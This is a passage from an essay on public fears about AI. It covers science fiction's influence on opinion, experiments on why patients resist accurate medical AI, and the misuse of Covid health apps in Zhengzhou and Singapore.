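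That shows that people draw on films when an interviewer asks for a nightmare scenario, but not that the films frightened them. The students did not usually treat the films as predictions, though they thought milder versions of the same problems could be real.

People's own accounts of what influenced them don't help much either. *Shaping Machines in Our Image* (2026) reports that 67.5% of 151 students surveyed at an Indian university acknowledged science fiction films as a primary influence on their views of AI. When 622 people in the British survey described AI in their own words, only 14 mentioned fiction, two of whom named *The Terminator*. The two groups differ in many ways, but the contrast resembles the one between prompted and open poll questions: people readily agree that films influenced them when asked, but rarely mention films unprompted.

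To test whether films influence people's views or are merely cited in discussing them, researchers have to expose a randomly chosen group to a stimulus and compare it with a group that wasn't exposed. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter did a version of this with 1,000 Americans and described it for the political science site Good Authority. They asked everyone about autonomous weapons and about which popular science fiction films and series they had seen. Half answered the film questions first, so that they would have killer robots in mind when answering the questions about weapons. The researchers also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" increased opposition.

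Neither change had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. With two groups of about 500, a difference smaller than roughly six percentage points can't be distinguished from chance, so Young and Carpenter could have missed a small effect. People who had watched a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if they had answered the film questions first. But whatever draws people to films about dangerous robots may also make them wary of real ones. Survey results also differ on the direction of the link. In 2022, Paul Brewer and colleagues found that Americans who watched more science fiction were more supportive of AI.

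Carpenter concludes from related polling that campaigners against killer robots are drawing on a fear people already have. When she and Young asked people to explain their opposition, few mentioned science fiction. Most gave moral or tactical reasons for not letting a machine decide to kill.

Recent experiments on texts about AI are the closest evidence on how stories affect opinion. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) compared descriptions that made AI sound human with plainer ones and found a negligible immediate effect. Reading about risks, however, did shift people's views within a single session, so the content of a text may matter more than whether it suggests that the machine has a mind. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages for campaigners on 1,063 people. They argue that messages about jobs,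 relationships or mental health raise public concern, while warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise people for long. If they are right, a film about the end of the world is a poor way to change people's minds about AI.

All of these experiments are limited as evidence about films because they measure the effect of one more prompt or text on people who already know the Terminator. A lifetime of robot films could have changed people's views a great deal even if one more changes nothing, and researchers can no longer find a comparison group of Americans who grew up without them. However, the fear is older than the films. Pintér's (2026) Hungarian review of the research, *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása*, traces it back to myths such as Pandora's box and describes science fiction's influence on the public as complex and heavily dependent on context.

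A film with a small average effect on viewers could still influence a government. Reagan could still have ordered the military to investigate after seeing *WarGames*, even if the film had left a thousand other viewers unchanged.

### Distraction or vocabulary

Many critics, including Cave and colleagues, argue that Terminator imagery directs attention to the wrong problem. A quarter of the people who described AI in Cave and colleagues' survey mentioned robots, and the researchers worry that such people will think about armed machines when they should be thinking about biased algorithms. The researchers also say that exaggerated fears could keep useful systems, such as those that improve medical diagnosis, out of use.

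The critics' argument assumes that fear of one thing displaces fear of another. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested that assumption in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a Zurich research network. People who had just encountered dramatic warnings about AI remained, as a group, very concerned about its current problems. This is the best evidence available, and it goes against the critics. But the experiments measured only how worried people were. Parliaments have limited time and newspapers have limited space, so fear of Skynet could still crowd out discussion of biased algorithms in both.

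According to Pintér, the British media researcher Jenny Kitzinger interviewed scientists and policymakers and concluded in 2010 that they often use science fiction as an excuse not to answer public fears, by attributing those fears to films. Hoes called the long-term danger "sci-fi doom" when she announced her results. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a commentary that welcomed her finding, objected strongly to the phrase.

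Kitzinger has a point, because a fear can come from a film and still be correct. Reagan's fear came from *WarGames*, and Vessey confirmed within a week that it was correct. The film gave Reagan a way to ask about something that specialists had described for years in reports he probably hadn't read. The Budapest students used *The Matrix* similarly, to name a complicated idea quickly and then discuss how much of it might come true.

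Vicsek and Pinter found, however, that the students could describe terrible futures vividly but had little to say about good ones beyond better hospitals and schools, partly because they knew few stories about them. The vocabulary also suits the fear of losing control of AI much better than the fear of a state reprogramming it. "Skynet" conveys loss of control in a single word, but no equally famous name exists for a medical system that works perfectly until a minister changes its instructions. A patient who compares the ministry's diagnostic program to the Terminator may really be afraid of the minister. If officials take him literally, they will assure him that the program cannot act on its own, which may be true but would not address his worry.

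## Why patients resist medical AI that outperforms doctors

Asking patients what they fear has limits, since many answer by mentioning a film. Researchers can learn more by telling people that a machine is at least as accurate as a doctor and seeing which one they choose. If people believe the accuracy figure and still prefer the doctor, the reason can't only be that they expect the machine to make more errors.

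Most people in these experiments still prefer the doctor, or at least want one involved. Researchers have found several causes, but they have rarely asked patients about the person or institution that controls the AI.

### What a machine might overlook

In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge identified "uniqueness neglect" as one cause of patients' resistance. This is a patient's belief that a machine will overlook what is unique about their case.

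In their first experiment, Longoni and colleagues offered business students a free assessment of their stress levels. Some students read that a doctor would make the diagnosis, others that a computer would. Both groups read that the provider had been right in 82% to 85% of earlier cases. About 40% of the students offered the doctor signed up, compared with about 27% of those offered the computer. The researchers also found that people would pay more to switch from a machine to a doctor than from a doctor to a machine. When the machine was clearly better than the doctor, people gave that advantage less weight than they gave the same difference between two doctors.

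People accepted the machine if it tailored its advice to the individual patient, if they were choosing for somebody else, or if it only supported a doctor who made the decision. The second condition is the most informative, because someone who thought machines were bad at medicine would presumably keep them away from other people too. These participants seem to have thought that a machine was fine for the average patient but that their own case was different.

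Some patients have reason to doubt that medical AI will work as well for them as for others. McRae, Anderson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 130 patients at a skin clinic in Alabama for *Patient perceptions of artificial intelligence integration in dermatology*. Black patients and those with darker skin were less willing to accept AI that assists a dermatologist, and differences in income or education did not explain this. Dark skin is rare in the images that developers use for training, and McRae and colleagues point out that patients with dark skin are more likely to be misdiagnosed as a result.

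An average can hide a problem like this. Suppose that a system errs in 3% of all cases and doctors in 5%, but that the system errs in 10% of cases among the tenth of patients with the darkest skin. It then errs in only about 2.2% of the others. A dark-skinned patient who insists on a doctor has understood the figures better than the ministry that quotes the average to her. (The numbers are invented.)

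A second cause is that people overestimate how well they understand the way doctors reach a diagnosis, according to *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (2021), by Romain Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge. Participants rated how well they understood the way a doctor or an algorithm does this, then wrote an explanation and rated their understanding again. Writing the explanation lowered their ratings more for the doctor than for the algorithm, because they had already known that they didn't understand the algorithm.

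Many patients even say they would give up some accuracy for an explanation. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 survey of 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries. About 70% preferred an accurate AI whose reasoning they could follow to a more accurate one whose reasoning they could not. Patients weren't told how much more accurate the second AI was, so some may have imagined a trivial difference. If Cadario and colleagues are right, patients can't follow many doctors' reasoning either, though a doctor can at least answer questions.

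The same illusion might affect the fear of redirection. A patient who feels that he can follow his doctor's reasoning may also feel, probably wrongly, that he would notice if the ministry had given her orders.

### Eight ways to change a patient's mind

Robertson, Woods and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*, tested several remedies for this resistance at once. They first interviewed 24 patients in Tucson, Arizona. Most said they would see only a cancer specialist, even after hearing that an AI laboratory was more accurate. Some, especially non-white patients, distrusted the health system and described visits where nobody had listened to them. A few believed that God would work through a human doctor.

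The main study was a vignette experiment, in which people judge short invented situations that differ in a few details. YouGov surveyed 2,675 American adults in early 2021, with extra respondents from ethnic minorities. Each imagined that a family doctor suspected they had leukaemia or sleep apnoea and wanted a second opinion. They could see Dr Williams, a specialist, or go to the Med-X clinic, where a nurse would draw blood and an AI would do the whole analysis. Insurance would cover only one of the two, and the patient would pay the same for either.

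After weighting to match the US population, 52.9% chose the human doctor and 47.1% chose the AI clinic. These figures combine all versions of the story, in which the researchers varied eight details at random. About half of the respondents read that the AI was more accurate than specialists, and half were not told this.

| Detail that varied | Odds ratio for choosing the AI | Clear effect? |
| --- | --- | --- |
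| Studies prove the AI more accurate than specialists | 1.48 | Yes |
| A trained counsellor at the AI clinic listens for 45 minutes | 1.27 | Yes |
| The family doctor routinely recommends the AI clinic | 1.25 | Yes |
| The AI tailors its advice using 36 measurements | 1.11 | No |
| The AI is free of racial bias | 1.10 | No |
| The AI is free of financial bias | 1.10 | No |
| Severity of the illness | 0.98 | No |
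| The family doctor will explain the result and use it in her own judgement | 0.88 | No |

The statement about accuracy led roughly ten more people in every hundred to choose the AI clinic. The odds ratio of 1.48 doesn't mean that 48% more people chose it, because odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 42 out of 100 people choose the AI clinic without the statement, the odds are 42 to 58, or 0.72. Multiplying that by 1.48 gives odds of 1.07, or about 52 people out of 100. (The 42% and 52% are illustrative, but they average 47%, as in the real sample.) Given the statistical uncertainty, the true gain could be anything from about 5 to 14 percentage points.

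That was the largest of the eight effects, but it was still modest. On these figures, almost half of the people who had just read that the AI was better than a specialist chose the specialist anyway. Some of them may not have believed it. Accuracy clearly matters to patients, but it doesn't determine their choice on its own.

The results also complicate the idea of uniqueness neglect. Longoni and colleagues removed the resistance by describing the machine's advice as personal. Robertson and colleagues described an AI that used 36 facts about the patient and found no clear effect, although their data can't rule out a small one. A person who asked about the patient's life and values did help. Perhaps patients don't much doubt that a machine can take in enough facts about them, but they may want somebody to have heard them.

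The last row of the table surprised Robertson and colleagues most. They had expected people to accept AI more readily if their own doctor would interpret the result, but this made no clear difference. That fits badly with Longoni's finding that patients stop resisting AI when it only supports a doctor. One possible reason is that the family doctor promised to explain the result from either clinic, which gave respondents no particular reason to choose the AI.

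Of the eight statements, the one about financial bias comes closest to addressing redirection. It assured people that drug companies and insurers did not influence the AI's recommendations. Practice Fusion sold that kind of influence when it let an opioid company pay for an alert to doctors. The assurance had no clear effect in the whole sample. Among Native Americans it raised the odds by a factor of 1.86, but with eight statements and five ethnic groups, a few such results will turn up by chance.

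### Doctor alone or doctor with AI

In hospitals, a doctor usually sees the AI's output and makes the decision, so patients seldom have to choose between a doctor and a machine. The evidence on what patients think of doctors using AI this way looks contradictory.

Riedl, Hogeterp and Reuter (2024), in *Do patients prefer a human doctor, artificial intelligence, or a blend*, asked 1,183 people in Germany, Austria and Switzerland to imagine twelve visits to a health centre. Each visit involved a doctor, a doctor with AI or an AI alone, in one of four medical specialities. People preferred the doctor alone, followed by the doctor with AI and then the AI alone, and the differences in trust were large. Responses for psychiatry differed from those for the other specialities, most of all when the doctor used AI.

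In the hospital survey, by contrast, only 6.6% of patients wanted doctors to make the diagnosis alone. Busch and colleagues had asked them to suppose that AI and doctors were about equally accurate. Most patients (72.9%) wanted both to work on the diagnosis and the doctor to make the final decision, while 13.6% wanted the two to have equal authority. Only 4.4% wanted the AI to make the diagnosis alone.

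Part of the difference may come from the wording. Riedl's questions described the second option as a doctor "supported by the chatbot", and the researchers collected the answers in 2022, when most people had little experience of chatbots, most of it poor. A diagnosis that doctors and AI "make together" sounds like extra care. The method may also matter, because a patient who picks from a list can have both without giving anything up, while one who imagines a particular visit may wonder why the doctor needs help. McRae and colleagues describe an experiment by Reis and others in which people trusted identical medical advice less, and found it less empathetic, if they believed that an AI had written it. Adding that a doctor had also worked on it made little difference.

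When the Alabama patients were asked whose advice they would trust if a dermatologist using AI disagreed with an AI app, 73.8% chose the dermatologist and 1.5% the app, while the rest trusted both equally or neither. When the disagreement was between two dermatologists, 40% trusted the one using AI and 32% the one without it, a gap that could easily be due to chance in a group of 130. Patients clearly prefer a doctor using AI to AI alone, but whether they prefer one to a doctor without AI seems to depend on how researchers ask.

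In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) studied what bothers people about a doctor's use of AI. In the first of their two German experiments, 489 people imagined four visits to an eye doctor. For one group, the doctor worked without AI. For another, an AI marked features in the retinal images and the doctor made the diagnosis. For the third, the AI also suggested a diagnosis, which the doctor checked.

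On a seven-point scale, average trust in the decision was 5.28 without AI, 5.37 with an AI that only marked the images, and 5.00 with an AI that suggested a diagnosis. People in the diagnosis group were also more likely to think that their individual circumstances would get too little attention, but this result disappeared when the researchers included participants who had misremembered what the AI did. The differences are small, and people said they were about equally likely to follow the advice in all three cases.

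Many participants worried that a tired or hurried doctor would just pass on the machine's answer. Several suggested that the doctor should form an opinion before seeing the AI's suggestion. Schaffernak and colleagues tested this on another 570 people. When the doctor saw the images and the AI's output together, a suggested diagnosis lowered trust by 0.64 points compared with marked images. When the doctor judged the images first, the gap shrank to about 0.18 points and was no longer distinguishable from chance.

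So the participants objected to a doctor who might have stopped thinking, not to AI as such. Most of them were part-time students in their twenties, and older patients may see it differently.

In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 81% of respondents wanted human and AI input together even if the AI read scans better than people. AI already matches or beats specialists at some kinds of image-based diagnosis. Whether it is rational to add a less accurate doctor to a more accurate AI depends on what the doctor does when the two disagree.

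Suppose again that the AI errs in 3% of cases and the doctor in 5%, independently of each other, and that both read 10,000 scans that either show a tumour or don't. The AI is wrong on 300 scans, and the doctor is right on 285 of those. She is wrong on another 485 that the AI gets right. If she always overrules the AI when they disagree, the hospital gets her 500 errors and gains nothing from buying the AI. If she always defers to it, the hospital gets the AI's 300. The two together do better than the AI alone only if she corrects more errors than she adds. For example, if she corrects the AI on 100 of the 285 scans and wrongly overrules it on 50 of the 485, the total falls to 250.

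A hurried doctor may not manage this, but the 81% are not necessarily asking for worse medicine.

A doctor with the final say protects against more than errors. She can consider what is unusual about a patient, refuse a change the ministry has ordered, or cancel tests that an AI agent requested on its own. A patient could want her there for any of these reasons, so the large majorities for human involvement are very weak evidence of any particular fear.

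### Who controls the system

Expected errors seem to be a fairly small part of why patients resist medical AI. *Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology* (Maclean, Aniq and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 162 people attending London hospitals for scans in 2023 and early 2024. Only 29% thought AI would make more errors than doctors, while 36% thought it would make fewer. Yet half would not trust a computer to make medical decisions, and 71% thought doctors should be responsible for decisions involving AI. Almost all (93%) said it was important to be treated as a person and not a number. Some also worried about privacy, with 43% expecting AI to make their confidential health data less safe and 15% expecting it to make the data safer.

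The last answer suggests another kind of distrust, because people who worry about health data usually worry about who might get hold of them. In the international survey, 53% of patients were concerned about the protection of their data. But patients could have meant hackers, insurers, an employer or the police, and neither questionnaire included a question about which.

In a Chinese study, *Did Artificial Intelligence Invade Humans?*, Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2022) first told 446 people that surgical robots were as accurate as specialist surgeons. On a five-point scale, willingness to have the operation averaged 4.47 with a surgeon, 3.85 with a surgeon assisted by AI and 3.40 with an AI working alone. So people in China also preferred a human surgeon, even when told that robots were equally accurate.

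In a second experiment, 330 people judged a genetic test. They preferred a report in which a doctor evaluated the AI's results to one that the AI produced alone. Zhou and colleagues measured four possible reasons and calculated how much of this preference each could account for. Fears about privacy accounted for 27%, uniqueness neglect for 12.5%, and worry about the jobs of medical staff for 8%. A perceived threat to the country's health care system had no clear effect.

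One of the privacy statements was about "using my personal data for other purposes without my authorization", which is almost exactly what function creep means. So in this experiment, a fear related to redirection explained more of the resistance than the best-known explanation did. But the ranges of uncertainty for the two overlap, so their order could be due to chance. The privacy score also combined four statements, including ones about leaks and about collecting too much information, and a genetic test is bound to make people think about privacy. Participants also weren't told that the two reports were equally accurate.

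Fear of the state shows most clearly in data from Singapore. *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Toh, Chan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 596 members of an online panel there in 2023. 87% had some or a lot of fear that AI would lead to more data collection and mass surveillance, and 58% had a lot. 51% had some or a lot of fear that AI would harm people unintentionally, and 45% feared a loss of control to machines. Most respondents trusted medicine, with 95% having some or a lot of trust in doctors and 83% in the health system.

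The 87% figure needs careful interpretation because people could agree with the statement, "I believe that AI will lead to increased data collection and mass surveillance", as a forecast without being afraid. The statement also combines mass surveillance with data collection, and hardly anyone would deny that AI leads to more data collection. It concerned AI in general, not medical AI, and it didn't say whether a state or a company would do the surveillance.

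Still, Singaporeans had good reason to think of their government, because they had recently used TraceTogether, a Covid contact-tracing system whose data the police could obtain. Toh and colleagues cite another survey from 2023 in which 60% of Singaporeans had high or complete confidence in their government to develop, use and govern AI. The two results are compatible, because people may trust a government overall and still expect it to watch them.

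The same survey included a conjoint analysis, in which respondents repeatedly chose between invented hospital AI systems that differed in several features, and the researchers worked out from the choices how much each feature counted. Who bears responsibility for the system's suggestions accounted for 31.5% of the decision, how well someone can explain them for 27.7%, and whether anyone had tested the system for discrimination for 15.9%. The quality of the suggestions accounted for only about 9%, but the options for quality ranged from "as good as a doctor's" to "much better". The result suggests that patients care little about accuracy beyond a doctor's level, but it doesn't show that they would accept less.

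The six features did not include who owned the system or who else would see the data. Nearly nine in ten respondents thought that AI would bring surveillance, but the experiment did not let them choose a system that monitored people less.

Research on patients typically doesn't measure concern about who controls medical AI. Busch and colleagues asked 20 questions about attitudes to AI, on topics from X-rays to costs, but none about who controls it. In the American experiment, everyone read that Med-X was proprietary and would absorb their data after removing their names. Because every version included these details, the results can't show how many people they put off.

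Robertson and colleagues asked how much people trusted AI companies, on an eleven-point scale. Some 54% leaned towards trust, compared with 70% for hospitals and 79% for their own doctor or other provider. Each extra point of trust in the companies was associated with 1.29 times the odds of choosing the AI clinic. A difference of about a point and a half in trust was therefore associated with as large a difference in choices as proof of the AI's superior accuracy. This is a correlation, and people who like AI may trust the companies for that reason, but it suggests that patients consider who is behind the AI even when nobody mentions it.

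Researchers could easily test this properly by keeping the AI's accuracy the same in the Med-X story and varying who owns the clinic: a local hospital, the health ministry or a foreign company. They could also vary whether the police can ask for results and whether the owner can change the system's rules without outside approval. If fewer participants chose the AI when the ministry could change the rules on its own, that would be direct evidence of a fear of redirection. If not, the fear would matter less to patients than the 87% suggests. Patient research has so far shown that something other than expected errors keeps people from using accurate systems, but it has barely tested whether fear of redirection is one of the reasons.

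### Would familiarity help?

Robertson and colleagues think the resistance may fade as people get used to medical AI, and they mention self-driving cars as one way people could become more comfortable with such systems.

Some evidence supports this. In the hospital survey, 83% of the patients who called themselves AI experts had a positive view of AI in medicine, compared with 38% of those who had never heard of AI. The London patients were also more favourable than patients in a 2019 Dutch study that used similar questions. But people who like AI are more likely to read about it, so the positive view may have come before the knowledge. Maclean and colleagues point out that the difference between London and the Netherlands could be cultural. Neither comparison followed the same patients over time.

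Other evidence conflicts with this. The Pew polls found that young Americans use chatbots a great deal but have become more wary of AI in recent years. Patients in very poor health, who see the most of hospitals, also like medical AI least. About 56% of them had a negative view of it, compared with 7% of those in very good health. Busch and colleagues suggest that depression or bad experiences such as a wrong diagnosis could explain this, and that people may become more cautious when AI is more likely to be used on them.

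A more basic problem is that people who use a system learn a lot about its errors but little about whoever controls it. Suppose a patients' association records 1,000 diagnoses and finds 30 errors. That result is more than 100 times as likely if the true error rate is 3% as if it is 5%, so a sceptic who expected 5% should change her mind.

Now suppose she thinks it equally likely that the ministry has a 2% or a 0.2% chance each year of turning the system against patients. Ten years without an abuse have a probability of about 82% at the higher rate and 98% at the lower, so a decade of good behaviour should lower her belief in the higher rate only from 50% to about 45%. One known abuse in the eleventh year would raise it to about 89%.

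## Covid health apps put to other uses in Zhengzhou and Singapore

People can learn more about whoever controls a system from one known abuse than from years of good behaviour, but most suspicions of abuse are hard to prove. Two cases from the Covid pandemic are unusually well documented. In 2022, officials in Zhengzhou, China, used a health app to keep bank customers from protesting. Police in Singapore obtained contact-tracing data that the government had promised to use only against the virus.

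Both apps were automated public health systems, not advanced AI. They checked people against records or logged which phones had been close together. They could do nothing else on their own, so the cases offer no evidence about loss of control. The cases matter because the authorities in both places admitted that the apps had been put to other uses, so it is possible to trace how this happened and how people reacted.

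### Red codes for bank customers

China introduced health code apps in early 2020, and each province and city had its own version. The app gave its user a green, yellow or red code based on travel history and other data about infection risk. Chang and Luo (2022), in *Protesters in China accuse city officials of abusing its COVID passport app*, describe how residents had to scan a QR code at every public place they visited to show their colour. A green code let them in. A red code, which was meant only for people with Covid and their close contacts, shut them out of public places and public transport and, according to Quartz, could lead to quarantine. It could restrict a person almost as much as house arrest, but an official could impose it by having someone change a database entry.

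The Zhengzhou case began with a banking scandal. On 18 April 2022, four rural banks in Henan, whose capital is Zhengzhou, shut their online banking, supposedly for system upgrades. They later stopped counter withdrawals too, according to Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga*. Investigators found that a shareholder in all four banks had colluded with bank employees to attract deposits illegally through online platforms. Tens of billions of yuan were at stake, and the customers lived all over China. In late May, hundreds of them protested outside the Henan office of the banking regulator. Caixin's *Red Flag in Henan’s Bogus Red Health Codes* (2022) reports that many planned to gather in Zhengzhou again on 13 June.

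Several who made the trip told Chang and Luo that their codes were green when they left home but turned red when they scanned in at Zhengzhou's main railway station. Two said they ended up in a local school, where police told them to go home. Others tested the app by scanning Zhengzhou venue codes from outside the city, and their codes also turned red. At the time, official data showed no risk areas in Henan.

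The depositors had good reason to think the change was deliberate. When they compared their cases online, they found that they came from different provinces but had money in the same four banks. An employee on the city's hotline blamed a database error, but a random error was unlikely to have affected this particular group.

Complaints appeared on Chinese social media on 13 June and spread quickly. Some users called the app a "good citizen certificate", according to Thornton. Hu Xijin, the former editor of the nationalist newspaper Global Times, wrote that using the codes for other purposes would weaken public support for the system. South China Morning Post's *China’s Covid-19 health code system is ripe for abuse* reports that the state-run China Daily also called such tampering "one of the worst forms of abuse of power" and said the culprits should be punished if the allegations were true.

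On 22 June the city's discipline inspection authorities, who enforce Communist Party rules, published their findings. The head of the social management department in the city's epidemic prevention office and his deputy had decided on the red codes "without authorization". They had ordered three other officials to carry out the decision, including one who ran the "stability maintenance" department of a city party committee and one who worked for the municipal big data bureau. Of the 1,317 depositors who received red codes, 446 were already in Zhengzhou and 871 had scanned a Zhengzhou code from elsewhere. The authorities removed the department head from his post, demoted his deputy and disciplined the other three.

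An accuracy audit would probably have missed the 1,317 false codes, because they were very few for a city of more than 12 million people.

The findings didn't cover how the officials knew whose codes to change. Somebody must have passed on the banks' customer records, which would be a second case of function creep, since officials would have used bank data to choose whom to stop with the health system. One woman told Sixth Tone that the codes of four relatives on the same household registration had turned red along with hers, so the list may have included people who weren't customers of the banks.

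### The second wave

On 7 July, about two weeks after the punishments, depositors' codes began turning red again. Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022) quotes one depositor as saying that around 400 of them had planned to arrive in Zhengzhou the next day. Nine people in different provinces reported red codes although they had not left their home cities. One man in Shenzhen claimed that the authorities had quarantined him because of his red code.

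The provincial health commission blamed a switch of health code systems, according to Global Times' *Authority in C.China Henan cites 'switch of systems'* (2022). Zhengzhou's big data bureau cited "technical issues" during an upgrade the night before and said it had fixed them by 8 a.m.

Many depositors did not believe this, partly because their codes turned green as soon as they called the city hotline. A homemaker in Shandong province, for example, saw her red code at 6 a.m., called two hours later and had a green code within minutes. An official may have quietly removed her from a list, but the timing also fits a repair that the bureau completed at about 8 a.m.

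It is harder to explain why these particular people were affected. A faulty upgrade might have restored an old copy of the database that still contained the June list, which would account for both the error and the people it affected, but this is a guess that no official offered. Even if it were right, the city would have kept the list after punishing the people who used it. A commentary in People's Daily, the party's main newspaper, demanded severe punishment for whoever was responsible, rather than just a quiet correction.

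### A promise in Singapore

Singapore's government launched TraceTogether on 20 March 2020. When two users were close to each other, their phones exchanged encrypted IDs by Bluetooth and stored them for 25 days. If one of them tested positive, the health ministry could decrypt the IDs and find the people at risk. The app recorded whom a person had been near but not where, because it did not collect GPS locations. In June the government added a small token for people without smartphones. A separate system, SafeEntry, recorded which public places people entered.

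Few people used the app at first. *The Fallibility of Contact-Tracing Apps* (2020) reports 860,000 users after two weeks, or 16% of the population. In a poll that the South China Morning Post (2020) reported that May, 45% of respondents had heard of the app but not downloaded it, mainly because they did not want the government to trace their movements.

The government responded with assurances. The TraceTogether website stated that "data will only be used for COVID-19 contact tracing", according to Engadget's *Singapore police can access data from the country's contact tracing app*. In June 2020 Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge of the country's digital programme, said there was no intention to use TraceTogether to catch people breaking existing rules. Strictly speaking, he promised less than the website did, because he was not talking about serious crime. By November, 68% of Singaporeans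 in one survey had quite high or very high confidence that the government would use the data only for contact tracing, according to CSIS's *Singapore’s Updated TraceTogether Privacy Policy Could Erode Public Trust*.

The government also pressured people to join TraceTogether. It had required migrant workers to do so since May. In the autumn it announced that everyone would have to use TraceTogether to enter public venues, and that social restrictions would ease further only if 70% of the population joined.

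On 4 January 2021 Christopher de Souza, a member of parliament, asked whether the police could use TraceTogether data. Desmond Tan, a minister of state, said they could, and the government changed the privacy statement on the website the same day. Tan's *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used* (2021) explains that the Criminal Procedure Code lets the police obtain any data for criminal investigations. Asia Law Network's *Why is everyone suddenly buzzing about TraceTogether?* quotes the relevant section, which allows a police officer to order anyone with access to a computer to hand over data that the officer considers "necessary or desirable" for an investigation.

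The next day Balakrishnan told Parliament that he had not thought of the code when he gave his assurance, according to Mothership (2021). He also disclosed that the police had already used the data once, in a murder investigation. The murder took place in May 2020, the month before his assurance. Malay Mail (2021) reported that K Shanmugam, the minister for law and home affairs, said the police would use the data only for very serious offences.

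Many Singaporeans felt cheated. Teo Yi-Ling, a security researcher in Singapore, said people thought they had been "baited and switched". Some users deleted the app or used it less. One citizen told the BBC that feeling watched bothered them less than the government's new exception to a promise it had made many times. That fits with the police having used the data in a single murder inquiry, which could hardly have affected many users.

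On 8 January the government acknowledged its error and announced a law in the Smart Nation and Digital Government Office's statement *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021). Ministers introduced the bill in February. It limited police use of the data to seven categories of serious offences, including murder, terrorism, kidnapping and rape, and set harsher penalties for officials who misused the data. The bill narrowed the access police had under the Criminal Procedure Code but still allowed more than the government had promised the public.

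Pritam Singh, the leader of the opposition Workers' Party, supported the bill, though he would have preferred contact tracing to be the only use. His colleague Sylvia Lim asked who would decide whether a crime qualified. She pointed out that the law would cover some riots but not others, depending on how badly the victims were injured, and said the investigator should not decide this alone.

### False output and a second user

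In Zhengzhou, officials falsified the system's output, which made healthy people appear to be a danger to others, and station staff had no reason to doubt it. In Singapore, every record stayed accurate and contact tracers could go on using the data, but a law older than the app gave a second user access to it without any change to the software. The Zhengzhou case is much closer to the fear that a state will reprogram a system. The Singapore case is the more ordinary kind of function creep, and probably the more common one, because it requires no false data and often no new decision by anyone senior.

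A person given a false red code finds out when they are stopped at the station, but someone whose contact records the police have copied sees no change. If de Souza had not asked his question, most Singaporeans might not have learned of the police's access for a long time.

The two cases needed different safeguards. If outsiders had checked every red code in Zhengzhou against a positive test or a recorded contact, they could have found the false ones within hours. The same check in Singapore would have found nothing wrong. Preventing other uses of the data there would have required either a narrower law from the start or a system that left the government with no data to share.

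Australia barred law enforcement by law from using data from its COVIDSafe app, to encourage more downloads after too few people had installed it, according to the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2021). Apple and Google offered a technical safeguard, a design in which phones keep the record of contacts and no government holds it centrally. Singapore had rejected that design as less effective.

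Even the second route mostly shifts the problem, because users who distrust the ministry would have to trust two foreign companies, Apple and Google, instead. *A Critique of the Google Apple Exposure Notification (GAEN) Framework* (2020) argues that once the technology is on everybody's phone, governments will think of other uses for it and find them proportionate. The protection then depends on how strictly the two companies control access, and both have given way to governments before, for example by removing apps from their stores.

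### What happened to trust and use

Gerald Giam, another opposition member of parliament, feared that the disclosure would reduce use of TraceTogether, but the available figures show a rise. The first four rows of the table cover the whole country, and the last covers visitors to one hospital.

| Date | Share using TraceTogether |
| --- | --- |
| Early April 2020 | 16% |
| July 2020 | 40% |
| December 2020 | More than 70% |
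| Early January 2021, as the news broke | Almost 80% |
| Mid-February 2021 | 94% of those over 50 and 86% of younger adults |

These figures are weak evidence of trust, because people knew they would soon need TraceTogether to enter a shopping centre. Confidence in the government seems to have mattered more while joining was voluntary. *Systematic scoping review of the implementation, adoption, use, and effectiveness* describes a survey in which 54.3% of respondents had downloaded the app. Those with more confidence in the government were more likely to have done so, while the number of local Covid cases made no clear difference.

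The hospital figures come from *Public Perception of the Use of Digital Contact-Tracing Tools* (Huang, Tay and colleagues, 2022), the best study of opinion before and after the disclosure. Researchers interviewed 4,097 patients and visitors at two clinics between July 2020 and February 2021, and asked them to name their three main concerns about contact-tracing technology. Software then scored each word from –1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive) and added up the scores. The average was lowest in January 2021, when the media reported that the police could use the data.

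The study is weak evidence that the news hurt trust. The researchers interviewed different people each month, so they could not see whether any one person's view changed. Scores had already become more negative before the news, after the government announced compulsory check-ins. The method may also exaggerate the effect. A respondent who mentioned the Criminal Procedure Code may have received a lower score merely because "criminal" is a negative word.

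People had certainly heard the news. When Huang and colleagues asked about data security, 16% of the phrases they counted in January and February concerned the Criminal Procedure Code. People also said more often that the data was secure, so the controversy or the government's response to it may have reassured some of them.

In November 2020, two months before the disclosure, one respondent, a 46-year-old man, said that the authorities claimed to collect little data, but "you would not know if they changed it down the road". His fear of redirection turned out to be roughly right. He also said that nobody would notice such a change because people don't read the terms and conditions.

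Kang, Lee and colleagues, in *The Roles of Trust in Government and Sense of Community*, studied how trust was related to willingness to use the app. They surveyed 1,198 Singaporeans in January and February 2021 and 674 of them again in August. The analysis covers the 626 who had the app or a token. The first survey measured trust in the government, and the second measured privacy concerns, perceived benefits and whether people would use TraceTogether if it were optional.

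The results are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people differ from one another. People whose trust was one standard deviation higher had privacy concerns 0.39 standard deviations lower and rated the benefits 0.28 higher. Privacy concerns were only weakly related to willingness, which was 0.07 standard deviations lower among people whose concern was one standard deviation higher. Perceived benefits had a stronger link, with a one standard deviation increase going with 0.53 more willingness.

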